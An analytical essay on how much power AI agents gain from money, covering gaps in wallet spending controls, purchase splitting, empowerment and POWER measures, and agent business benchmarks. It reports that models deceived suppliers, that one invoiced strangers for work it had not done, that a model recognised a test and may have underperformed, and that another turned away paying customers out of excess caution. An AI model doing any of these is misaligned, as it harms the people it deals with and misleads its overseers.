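Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has announced wallets that let agents pay for data and software services. Papper explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that an owner will be able to set an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* describes a gap in these controls. The merchant list and the maximum transaction size apply to each payment separately, so they don't limit total spending. The allowance does limit the total, but only if the wallet updates it before checking the next payment. Agents often do several things at once, so an agent with $100 of its allowance left might send five payments of $80 at the same moment. Each could pass the check, for a total of $400. InfoQ noted that Cloudflare had not published how its allowance would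 handle simultaneous payments.

Khan tested a similar failure with AI usage costs. When several agents drew on a shared budget in parallel without coordinating their updates to the running total, they overspent in all 30 runs. When a lock made each agent wait its turn, they didn't overspend in any of 30 runs. Two other safeguards worked equally well, so the problem is easy to fix if someone remembers to add one.

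*AESP* reserves money while a payment is pending. Reserved sums count toward the agent's total, so five simultaneous payments can't all use the same $100. Knight lacked an equivalent, since its position limits for some trading groups didn't count outstanding orders.

Spending can also exceed a card's limit. Stripe warns that its spending totals may lag by up to 30 seconds, and that tips and fees added later can push a card over its limit. The delay hardly matters for a person making everyday purchases, but an agent making one $200 payment a second could in principle spend $6,000 in that time, whatever its daily cap.

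Metered services pose a different problem, because nobody knows exactly what a request to an AI model will cost until the model has finished. Enforcing a strict cap therefore means reserving enough money for the worst case. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Even that doesn't guarantee that spending will stay under the cap with reasoning models, which can generate large amounts of hidden text that the provider also charges for.

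Permissions that agents pass to each other can have the same gap. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, one agent can authorize another to spend up to 50 cents on a task. The protocol's verifier doesn't add up what the second agent spends, so the software running the agents has to keep track.

How much an agent could spend also depends on how overlapping limits combine. On Stripe's cards, the strictest limit applies. Under *AESP*, an agent with several spending policies can make a payment if any one of them permits it. An agent with an everyday limit of $100 per payment and an emergency limit of $1,000 might therefore be capped at $100 per payment under Stripe's rule and $1,000 under *AESP*.

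### Splitting purchases to avoid approval

Approval thresholds have the same weakness as caps on single payments. The dental practice requires its manager's approval for purchases above $200, but its agent could buy $600 worth of gloves in three orders of $200 without asking.

Economists have studied how people respond to thresholds like this in government purchasing. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, examined a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms could bid on contracts below certain values. Contracts above those values still had to be open to competition. Officials estimated each contract's value themselves, so they could keep the estimate low in order to choose the bidders. If they did, contracts would pile up just below the new thresholds after the reform but not before it.

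*Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, an earlier draft by Palguta and Pertold (2015), covers more than 45,000 contracts between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion. In a band about $12,500 wide just below the threshold, the number of contracts rose by 156 percent for construction, 113 percent for goods and 182 percent for services. In construction, the cluster stayed at the legal threshold even as inflation raised building costs, which suggests that officials were responding to the rule and didn't just happen to need many projects of that size. The probability that a firm with untraceable owners won a contract just below the threshold also tripled.

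These figures show that officials kept contracts under the threshold, but not how. An official can split a purchase into parts or write down a lower estimate. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to distinguish the two practices in Colombia. In their example, an official needs something that costs $7,250, but purchases above $7,112 require a more complicated auction. The official can either lower the estimate to $6,900 or make two purchases of $4,000 each.

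Ivars and Olave Cruz studied about 120,000 national government contracts from 2018 to early 2024. Colombia sets different thresholds for public bodies with different budgets, so they could compare bodies of similar size that faced different thresholds. They found 60 percent more contracts than expected just below the lower of two thresholds and 27 percent more just below the upper one. At the lower threshold, officials mostly reduced their estimates. Splitting seems to have been more common at the upper threshold, but the evidence is indirect. Many of the larger contracts were missing, and officials may have abandoned some of those purchases instead of splitting them.

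Avoiding a threshold isn't always harmful. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation in Italian public works. It reduced the number of bidders, but it had a mixed effect on discounts and positive effects on other outcomes.

These studies are about officials, so they aren't evidence that AI agents split purchases. But splitting would be easier for an agent. In Ivars and Olave Cruz's model, officials are discouraged from splitting by the extra work of running an auction for each contract. An extra x402 payment costs an agent almost nothing beyond the price. Even an agent with no bad motive will make many small purchases that never reach the manager if it reorders each item as stocks run low.

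Records can help catch splitting. Ivars and Olave Cruz flagged contracts when the same buyer made similar purchases within seven days, with values within 30 percent of each other. They call this method naive, because a careful official could vary the amounts or spread the purchases over the year. A company could run the same check on its agent's payments, but the agent could evade it in the same ways. A cap on total spending is more reliable, since it limits the loss however the agent divides its purchases.

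### Within the limit but outside the authority

Some purchases break the owner's rules without exceeding any spending cap. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from a different seller, it stays within the card's limit but goes beyond what the company approved.

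Suppose the renewal costs $12,000, the new quote is $9,000, and the card has a total limit of $15,000. An agent that accepts the new quote saves $3,000 and stays within the limit, but it may still have made a bad purchase. The company may have chosen the original supplier because it had checked that supplier's security or already kept years of files there. The cheaper quote might also come from a fraudster.

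A card that works only with the named supplier would block this purchase. It would still let the agent buy the wrong product from that supplier, or a three-year contract when the company wanted one year. Many companies have people check for such cases. PYMNTS reports that 57 percent of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirmation call for outgoing payments. Without such a check, the agent's exposure is $15,000 however many suppliers the company has approved.

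## How does money turn into options?

Exposure measures how much money an agent could pay out, but not what the agent could get for it. G. A. Cohen, a philosopher, addressed the second question in *Freedom and Money*, which is about poverty. He argued that lacking money makes people less free, whereas Isaiah Berlin and others had held that poor people are as free as rich people and merely lack the means to use their freedom. Cohen imagined a woman who can't afford the train to Glasgow to visit her sister. She is able to walk to the platform and board, but the conductor will put her off the train. Paying the fare removes that interference, so the money gives her a freedom she didn't have before.

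Cohen compares money to tickets in a society where the state owns everything and each person's tickets list what they may do. A simple ticket might permit one visit to the opera. A more complex one lets the holder choose between packages of actions, such as A and B and C and D, or B and C and D and E. Cohen calls this "a disjunction of conjunctions of actions". Ten dollars works in much the same way. If a sandwich costs $6, a coffee $4 and a book $10, the holder can buy the sandwich and the coffee, or the book, but not the book and the coffee.

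In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen calls a sum of money only "tantamount to" a license of this kind, because a state ticket guarantees access and money does not. A shop can refuse to sell a sweater, or give it away. The buyer also has to know about the offer and be old enough to make a contract. Freiman's *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty* quotes a version of Cohen's comparison in which a sum of money "is" such a license.

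Cohen considers these exceptions minor, since shops seldom turn away people who can pay. They are more serious for AI agents, which some retailers ban. The form of the money can also prevent a purchase. Cohen mentions a bus conductor who accepts pound coins but won't change a ten-pound note. Similarly, an agent with $100 in stablecoins can't spend them at a shop that takes only cards.

Freiman disputes Cohen's comparison of capitalism with socialism, but he doesn't dispute that shops stop people who don't pay. He adds that a society that handed out sweaters by queue or lottery would still have to stop anyone who jumped the queue or took one without a winning ticket. A large balance may not help an agent get something that sellers ration in those ways.

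The permissions a banknote gives its holder aren't printed on it. Cohen thinks only our limited knowledge and intelligence prevent us from listing them all, and that a more powerful mind could do so by looking at a five-pound note. Anyone could list them in a very simple economy.

### Counting what a budget can buy

Economists call everything a buyer can afford the budget set. Its members are bundles, which are combinations of quantities, such as two boxes of gloves and one box of masks. With m dollars and prices p₁ to pₙ, a buyer can afford the quantities x₁ to xₙ if

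p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ m.

The buyer doesn't have to spend everything, so buying nothing is also a bundle.

Counting the bundles is easy if goods come in whole units that all have the same price, p. A buyer with a budget of m can then afford at most k units, where k is m/p rounded down. With n kinds of good, the number of affordable bundles is C(k + n, n), the number of ways to choose n things from k + n.

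A buyer with k coins can choose among C(n + k, n) bundles of n kinds of good when each unit costs one coin. Each bundle corresponds to one way of placing n dividers in a row of k coins. The buyer spends the coins before the first divider on the first kind of good, the coins between the first and second dividers on the second kind, and so on, and keeps any coins after the last divider. With $2 and two kinds of good at $1 each, there are C(4, 2) = 6 bundles: nothing, one of the first good, one of the second, two of the first, two of the second, or one of each.

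The table applies the formula to goods that cost $1 each. The last two columns show two measures of power, which the following sections explain.

| Kinds of good | Money | Affordable bundles | Empowerment (bits) | Expected value of the best bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 11 | 3.46 | 0.917 |
| 1 | $20 | 21 | 4.39 | 0.955 |
| 3 | $10 | 286 | 8.16 | 0.9965 |
| 3 | $20 | 1,771 | 10.79 | 0.9994 |

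An agent that can spend $10 on one kind of good has 11 options. Doubling its money gives it 21, while letting it buy three kinds gives it 286. But extra money sometimes adds more options than wider permission does. If the agent can already buy three kinds, a fourth raises the count from 286 to 1,001, while another $10 raises it to 1,771. Allowing more kinds of goods helps most when an agent has plenty of money and few kinds it may buy.

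The dental practice's agent is in that position. It can spend $2,000 a month on gloves, masks and cleaning products. Suppose each item costs $10, and ignore the practice's other rules. The agent can then choose from about 1.4 million possible bundles. Raising the monthly cap to $20,000 would give it about 1.3 billion. Keeping the cap at $2,000 but allowing two more kinds of good would give it about 2.9 billion, so expanding what an agent may buy can add more options than a tenfold increase in money.

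Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to judge which set of options offers more freedom of choice by counting the options in each. Thorstad's sheep-counting objection also applies to this method, since gloves in a second shade of blue would enlarge the dental agent's set as much as a new kind of medicine at the same price.

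When buyers can divide goods as finely as they like, as with fuel, there are infinitely many bundles, so counting them is useless. The natural replacement is the volume of the budget set, which Xu (2004) derives from three axioms in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*. With n kinds of good, doubling the money multiplies the volume by 2ⁿ, or eight for three kinds. The whole-unit count in the table rises about sixfold when the money doubles, and would approach eightfold with larger budgets.

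*The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, a reply to Xu, disputes "one and a half" of those axioms and proposes measuring how far the budget reaches along a fixed line from zero. Each point on the line represents goods in the same proportions, such as two boxes of gloves for every box of masks, so the distance shows how many of these standard baskets the money will buy. Doubling the money doubles the result however many kinds of goods there are, and permission to buy something outside the basket adds nothing. On this view, a balance adjusted for prices is already a good measure of freedom of choice. Giving a lot of weight to an agent's permissions therefore makes sense only if we value variety for its own sake or don't know which goods the agent will need.

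### Empowerment

Empowerment applies the idea of counting options to any agent, whether or not it uses money. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single measure to cover the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and a person's bank account, which they saw as special cases of the same thing. For a person, they wrote, "more money means more opportunities and more options."

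Their definition treats an agent's actions as a signal and the state that follows as the message received:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, or sequence of actions, and S is what the agent later observes. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits of information about A contained in S. This number depends on the probability that the agent picks each action, so the definition takes the maximum over all possible sets of these probabilities.

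In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of 286 bundles, someone who sees which bundle arrived learns exactly what the agent chose, and so gains log₂ 286 = 8.16 bits of information. Each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit.

Randomness lowers an agent's empowerment. If an agent can order from two suppliers and both ship a random item from the same stock, it has two possible actions but no empowerment, because its choice of supplier doesn't affect which item it is likely to get.

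The result also depends on which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which reveals the same page but feels different to the person turning it. Similarly, three orders of $200 and one order of $600 might put the same gloves in the dental practice's cupboard but leave different entries in its accounts. Someone who compares the accounts will therefore count more options than someone who compares only the cupboard's contents.

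### POWER

Turner and colleagues' POWER measures how well an agent could do at a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

In this formula, s is the agent's current state and R is a goal, expressed as a reward for each state. V* is the total reward the best possible plan would collect from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and E takes the average over all the goals under consideration. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the reward from a single step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

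Suppose the agent chooses one bundle from the table and keeps it forever, and each goal assigns every bundle an independent random value between 0 and 1. The formula for POWER then simplifies to the expected value of the best affordable bundle. Turner and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that can reach any state in one step and stay there.

The chance that all N bundles are worth less than x is xᴺ, so the best one is worth N/(N + 1) on average. A single bundle averages 1/2, the better of two averages 2/3, and the best of 11 averages 11/12, or about 0.917.

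POWER levels off quickly. With 286 bundles, the best is already worth 0.9965 out of a maximum of 1, so the 1,485 bundles added by a second $10 can raise POWER by only 0.003. They add 2.63 bits of empowerment, which keeps growing because it counts every new distinguishable outcome. A new option raises POWER only if it is better than all the others for some goal.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how far measures of these two types can diverge. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will respond. The first set is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. It gives the person eight possible moves at each of the three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second set lets the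 person reach any of the four goals but gives only 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximize the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches.

Across 50,000 randomly generated situations, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on reaching goals was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These tests made agreement more likely because every outcome was something a person might want.

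### What the formulas assume

The figures for the best bundle depend on some unrealistic assumptions, and the worst is probably that the bundles' values are independent. Someone who has little use for ten boxes of gloves will probably have little use for eleven. Suppose the 1,771 bundles fall into 20 groups, and all the bundles in a group have the same value. The expected value of the best bundle is then 20/21, or 0.952, instead of 0.9994. That is slightly less than the figure for 21 independent bundles.

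The leveling off comes from the assumption that values have a maximum. Suppose instead that values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that most bundles are worth little but a few are worth a great deal. In the four cases in the table, the best bundle would then be worth about 3.0, 3.6, 6.2 and 8.1, an increase of about 0.7 for each extra bit of empowerment. POWER's definition excludes unbounded values like these, but the example shows that more options can keep mattering when a rare find, such as a cure or a serious software flaw, is worth far more than an ordinary purchase.

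People usually give agents money for particular purposes, so the agents' goals also aren't random. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, in a world with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown goal, provided the goals don't favor any particular outcomes. When they do, an agent can have high empowerment and no ability to adapt. Counting bundles is therefore most informative about a general-purpose agent whose next task nobody knows, and less informative about one that only orders dental supplies.

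Both measures also assume that an agent chooses perfectly. As Turner and colleagues point out, you could buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They define a variant of POWER that uses the best plan an agent knows. If an agent knows how to reach only three of five outcomes, and values are again random between 0 and 1, the best outcome it can reach has an expected value of 3/4 instead of 5/6. Two agents with the same money can therefore differ in power because one is more skilled.

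The bundle count also simplifies the market by giving every good the same price and keeping that price fixed however much the agent buys. In real markets, different goods have different prices, and an agent that tried to rent every available server would drive up the price of servers.

### When one dollar decides

Balances can rise a dollar at a time, but many purchases can't be made in part. Suppose a company asks its agent to get a dataset that the supplier licenses only by the year, for $10,000. If the agent has $9,999, it can't do the job until it gets another dollar. Cohen's traveler likewise can't visit her sister if she is a pound short of the fare.

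If the license were the only thing for sale, an agent with less than $10,000 would have one option, to buy nothing. With $10,000 it would have two, so its empowerment would rise from zero to one bit. The next $9,999 would add nothing, because a second license costs another $10,000.

Cheap goods can hide this threshold. Suppose the agent can also buy research articles for $1 each. At $9,999 it has 10,000 options, since it can buy any number of articles from zero to 9,999. At $10,000 it has 10,002, including the license. Its empowerment rises by only 0.0003 bits, and the expected value of the best bundle barely changes. But if the agent's task requires the licensed dataset, its attainable utility for the task rises from zero to the maximum. An observer can notice this difference only by knowing which expensive purchases matter and what they cost.

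Spending limits create thresholds too. An agent with a million dollars and a cap of $5,000 per payment can't buy a license that costs more than the cap unless the supplier accepts installments. Sellers can also remove a threshold by offering smaller units. For example, some data services charge a few cents per request through x402. An agent's balance is a better guide to its power in such markets, because even a small increase in the balance lets it buy more.

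### When spending increases power

An agent's power can also rise while its balance falls. Suppose an agent runs an online shop for its owner and has $1,000. It spends $900 on a label printer, leaving $100. It then starts selling printed labels, which bring in $10 a day after expenses.

After 90 days the balance is back to $1,000, and the agent still has the printer. If prices haven't changed, it can now buy anything the original $1,000 would have bought, and it can also print labels. On day 140 it can afford a $1,500 purchase, which the original $1,000 would not have covered.

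The printer leaves the agent with less flexibility in the meantime. On day 10 it has only $200, so it couldn't cover a $500 repair. Whether the printer has made it more powerful depends on how far ahead we look. In POWER, a discount rate close to 1 gives heavy weight to what the agent can do months later, and a low one emphasizes the next few days. Empowerment requires a fixed number of steps, which Turner and colleagues criticize as an arbitrary choice. If each step is a day, the printer could lower the agent's measured empowerment over 10 steps but would raise it over 140.

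Equipment can add to an agent's power even before the agent has a use for it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure of that name, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, which Salge and colleagues explain as a preference for being prepared. A measure that counts only cash would record buying the corkscrew only as a loss.

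Much spending does reduce an agent's power. If the agent had spent $900 on fireworks and set them off, it would have the same $100 balance and nothing else.

### Does net worth fix the problem?

An obvious fix is to record net worth, which is cash plus the market value of other assets, minus debts. If the shop's agent could resell its printer for $600, its net worth after the purchase would be $700, a drop of 30 percent. That is closer to the truth than the 90 percent drop in its balance. Net worth also distinguishes buying the printer from buying the fireworks, which would leave the agent with a net worth of $100.

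But net worth still falls just as the agent's longer-term power rises. Recording the printer at its purchase price wouldn't solve this, because net worth would stay at $1,000. The market price reflects what other people would pay for the printer, while the agent's power depends on what the agent can do with it, which is the printer's value in use. If the printer lasts two years, it will bring in about $7,300. Other buyers wouldn't pay nearly that much, because they don't have the shop's customers.

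Some useful assets have no market price. A program that fits one company's accounts might save its agent hours of work every day and be worthless to anyone else. Access is even harder to price, because nobody can lawfully sell a stolen password.

Market value can also overstate an agent's power. If an agent owns a $600 printer but has no permission to use or sell it, the printer raises the agent's net worth without letting it do anything more. A large holding of a rarely traded cryptocurrency may look valuable at the latest price, but selling it all at once would push the price down.

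Subtracting debts causes a different error. If two agents have $1,000 each and one borrows another $9,000, both have a net worth of $1,000, but only the borrower can buy the $10,000 data license. Cash is the better measure for that purchase, though it ranked the shop's agent badly after the agent bought the printer. Comparisons between agents are better when they list cash, debts and equipment separately and note what each piece of equipment lets the agent do.

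## Does the same sum give every agent the same power?

Two agents can have the same cash, debts, equipment and permissions and still differ greatly in what they could bring about. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. John Rawls had proposed judging people's shares partly by their income and wealth. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who can't walk may have to spend much of her income on getting around, which her neighbor can do for free. Sen called what people are able to do and be their "capabilities", and argued that people with equal resources can have very unequal capabilities.

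In later work, Sen added that circumstances matter as well as personal differences. In a cold climate, for example, the same income leaves people less to spend on other things because they have to pay for heating. What an AI agent gets for its money likewise depends partly on its model, memory and tools, and partly on the sellers, prices and rules it deals with.

Conversion efficiency is how much an agent achieves with each dollar it has. Researchers can estimate it by giving several agents the same sum and task. Andon Labs, a research group that has AI models run businesses, has done this in a simulation and with real money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done it in a market for secondhand goods.

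### A simulated year with $500

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, with $500 to start. The model looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or send something other than what they promised, and others go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

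The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. An older model, Grok 4.3, finished with $35. An idle model would use up its $500 on the daily fee in 250 days, so Grok 4.3 did barely better than doing nothing.

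According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Small differences in price add up quickly when an agent reinvests its income. Suppose two agents each have $500 and sell cans of soda for $2.50, but one pays $1.00 a can and the other pays $1.40. The first can buy 500 cans and take in $1,250, while the second can buy 357 and take in about $893. If both spend everything on more soda and sell that too, the first will have $3,125 and the second about $1,590. The gap can't keep growing at this rate, because one vending machine can sell only a limited amount of soda.

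Each average covers only five or six runs, so small differences in rank mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Opus 5's average has a margin of $2,094 either way. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.3 is far too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

Under the model's instructions, unrealized profits don't count toward the final balance, so unsold drinks in the storeroom add nothing to the score on the last day. The balance also doesn't show how the model made its money, and Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers.

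Even the best models probably make far less than is possible with $500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's result.

### A model that recognized the test

By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, was twelfth with $9,628. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese outlet's summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that Fable identified the task as a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's going out of business as a possible trap and customer complaints as test questions.

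Fable also ran the business timidly. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought caution explained only part of the poor result, and 新智元 also mentions trouble with memory.

Fable 5.2's twelfth place is surprising. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models top Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, although neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when Epoch tried them on its own work. Fable may be worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks. It may also have underperformed because it didn't believe the business was real.

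There is some evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic checks its models' internal states for signs that they are treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic said little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. We therefore don't know what Fable would earn from a machine it believed was real, and its $9,628 is better evidence of the minimum it can earn with $500 than of the maximum.

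### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, uses real money and real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each came up with five businesses and ran them for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules barred the agents from contacting strangers to seek business and required them to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

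All 15 businesses lost money. The table's loss figures come from Andon Labs and its revenue figures come from Faisal. Spending is the sum of the two.

| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Total spending | Revenue per dollar spent | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $0 | $911 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $0.41 | $797 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $0.09 | $744 |

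MMM-Bench ranks models by profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but came second because it spent far more on advertising. It mainly sold same-day funeral programs and reports that builders need for energy-code permits. Its funeral business made two sales and had the largest loss of all, $503.

An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15 businesses. This can happen in any contest that scores only the final balance, because spending lowers the score at once and raises it only if enough customers buy before the contest ends. An agent that expects every plan to lose money does best by doing nothing. But an agent that can't build a website will also finish with $1,000, so the final balance doesn't distinguish it from a skilled agent that decided not to try.

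The final balances don't even measure how much profit the agents could have made. Each agent could have kept its $1,000 by leaving it alone, so its attainable utility for the goal of having as much money as possible after 77 hours was at least $1,000. All 15 finished with less than that, so the results reflect the agents' choices and luck more than what they could have achieved.

Astra's zero sales are particularly weak evidence of inability. Faisal reports that Astra bought only $65 worth of advertising for each business, wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for any of them, and asked people for help 21 times. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) says Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more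 to pessimism than to data. Astra's caution kept its losses down, but it also meant Astra learned little about whether anyone would buy.

The short time limit favored caution too. As with the label printer, money spent on a new business can take months to earn back. After 77 hours, Fable had working websites and some knowledge of which advertisements attract customers, but neither counted toward its score. Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about 26 sales and $1,640, slightly less than Fable spent, so even a competent human seller might have lost money on these businesses in three days.

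*Vending-Bench 2* doesn't reward inaction in the same way, because its daily fee eventually bankrupts an idle agent. When a test has no such fee, it helps to report sales and spending next to the balance, as the table does. By those figures, Fable looks much better than Gemini at turning money into revenue, and Astra seems to have come first because it spent little.

An earlier test had a similar problem. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) gave seven models $300 each, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100 on real-world transactions. Ranking them by the money they had left would mostly have rewarded sleeping, and it would have missed the $12,431 in invoices that one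 model sent to strangers for work it hadn't done.

### Bargaining with $100

Having agents buy and sell the same things is a more direct way to compare what they get for their money. *Project Deal* (2026) did this with 69 Anthropic employees, who each had a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then listed the items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with anyone.

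Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic compared sales of the same items across runs and estimated that an Opus agent earned $2.68 more per item than a Haiku agent when selling (p = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less when buying (p = 0.015). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. The median price was $12, so these effects are substantial. With $100, a Haiku agent paying $12 per item could buy eight items, while an Opus agent paying $9.55 could buy ten.

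One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Their items were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

How people told their agents to bargain mattered much less. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. In this market, at least, a person with the weaker model couldn't make up for it by telling the agent to bargain harder.

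There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The employees were volunteers, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Much of the gain also came at someone else's expense, because when a seller gets $2.68 more for an item, the buyer pays $2.68 more. An Opus agent's advantage would shrink if everyone else had Opus too, so conversion efficiency depends on the other participants in the market as well as on the agent.

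An agent can also make a bad purchase at a good price. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase would count as a successful trade, but it left him with a duplicate and less money to spend on anything else.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as even, and the averages were 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. When they ranked whole runs, 17 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Still, the fairness ratings suggest that an owner can't rely on satisfaction to tell how much an agent gets for its money.

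### Adjusting the total for efficiency

Political scientists have a similar problem when they measure the power of countries. Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that common measures such as GDP and military spending exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations. Such a country has to use much of what it produces to feed, police and protect its own people, which leaves less for influencing others. For example, China lost the Opium Wars to Britain in the mid-nineteenth century, although China had the larger economy.

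Beckley instead multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $1 trillion, but one has 50 million people and the other has 500 million. GDP per head is $20,000 in the first and $2,000 in the second, so the first country scores ten times as high.

Beckley tested this measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the previous 200 years, and it predicted the outcomes better than the gross measures did. When he substituted it for the usual measure of power in recent studies from leading journals, the statistical fit improved in most of them. Multiplication is a crude adjustment, and no theory requires this exact formula, but his results show that a simple correction for efficiency can make a measure of resources noticeably more accurate.

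AI agents also have upkeep costs, mainly the fees for running their models. *Vending-Bench 2* doesn't deduct these from the $500 starting balance. Andon Labs puts the fees for a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting them leaves Astra with $14,705 and Sol with $14,324, which cuts Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Astra still made more money in total, but if the fees count as money each agent used, Sol finished with about $24 for every dollar and Astra with about $12.

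Applied to agents, Beckley's measure would multiply an agent's spending limit by its conversion efficiency. Beckley uses GDP per head, a single published figure for each country, but an agent's conversion efficiency depends on the task. Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth at running a vending machine but made nearly all the sales in MMM-Bench. A figure from either test could mislead a company that wants an agent to negotiate server contracts. The company could measure efficiency on the job itself if the agent has only one narrow job, but for a general-purpose agent, several results on different tasks would be more informative than one average.

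### When a new model takes over an old limit

A spending limit chosen for one model becomes looser when a more capable model replaces it, because the new model can do more with the same money. The table compares the final balances of older and newer models from the same family in *Vending-Bench 2*, where each started with $500. The figures come from Andon Labs, except the one for Fable 5.2, which comes from 新智元.

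| Older model | Final balance | Newer model | Final balance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 0.8 |

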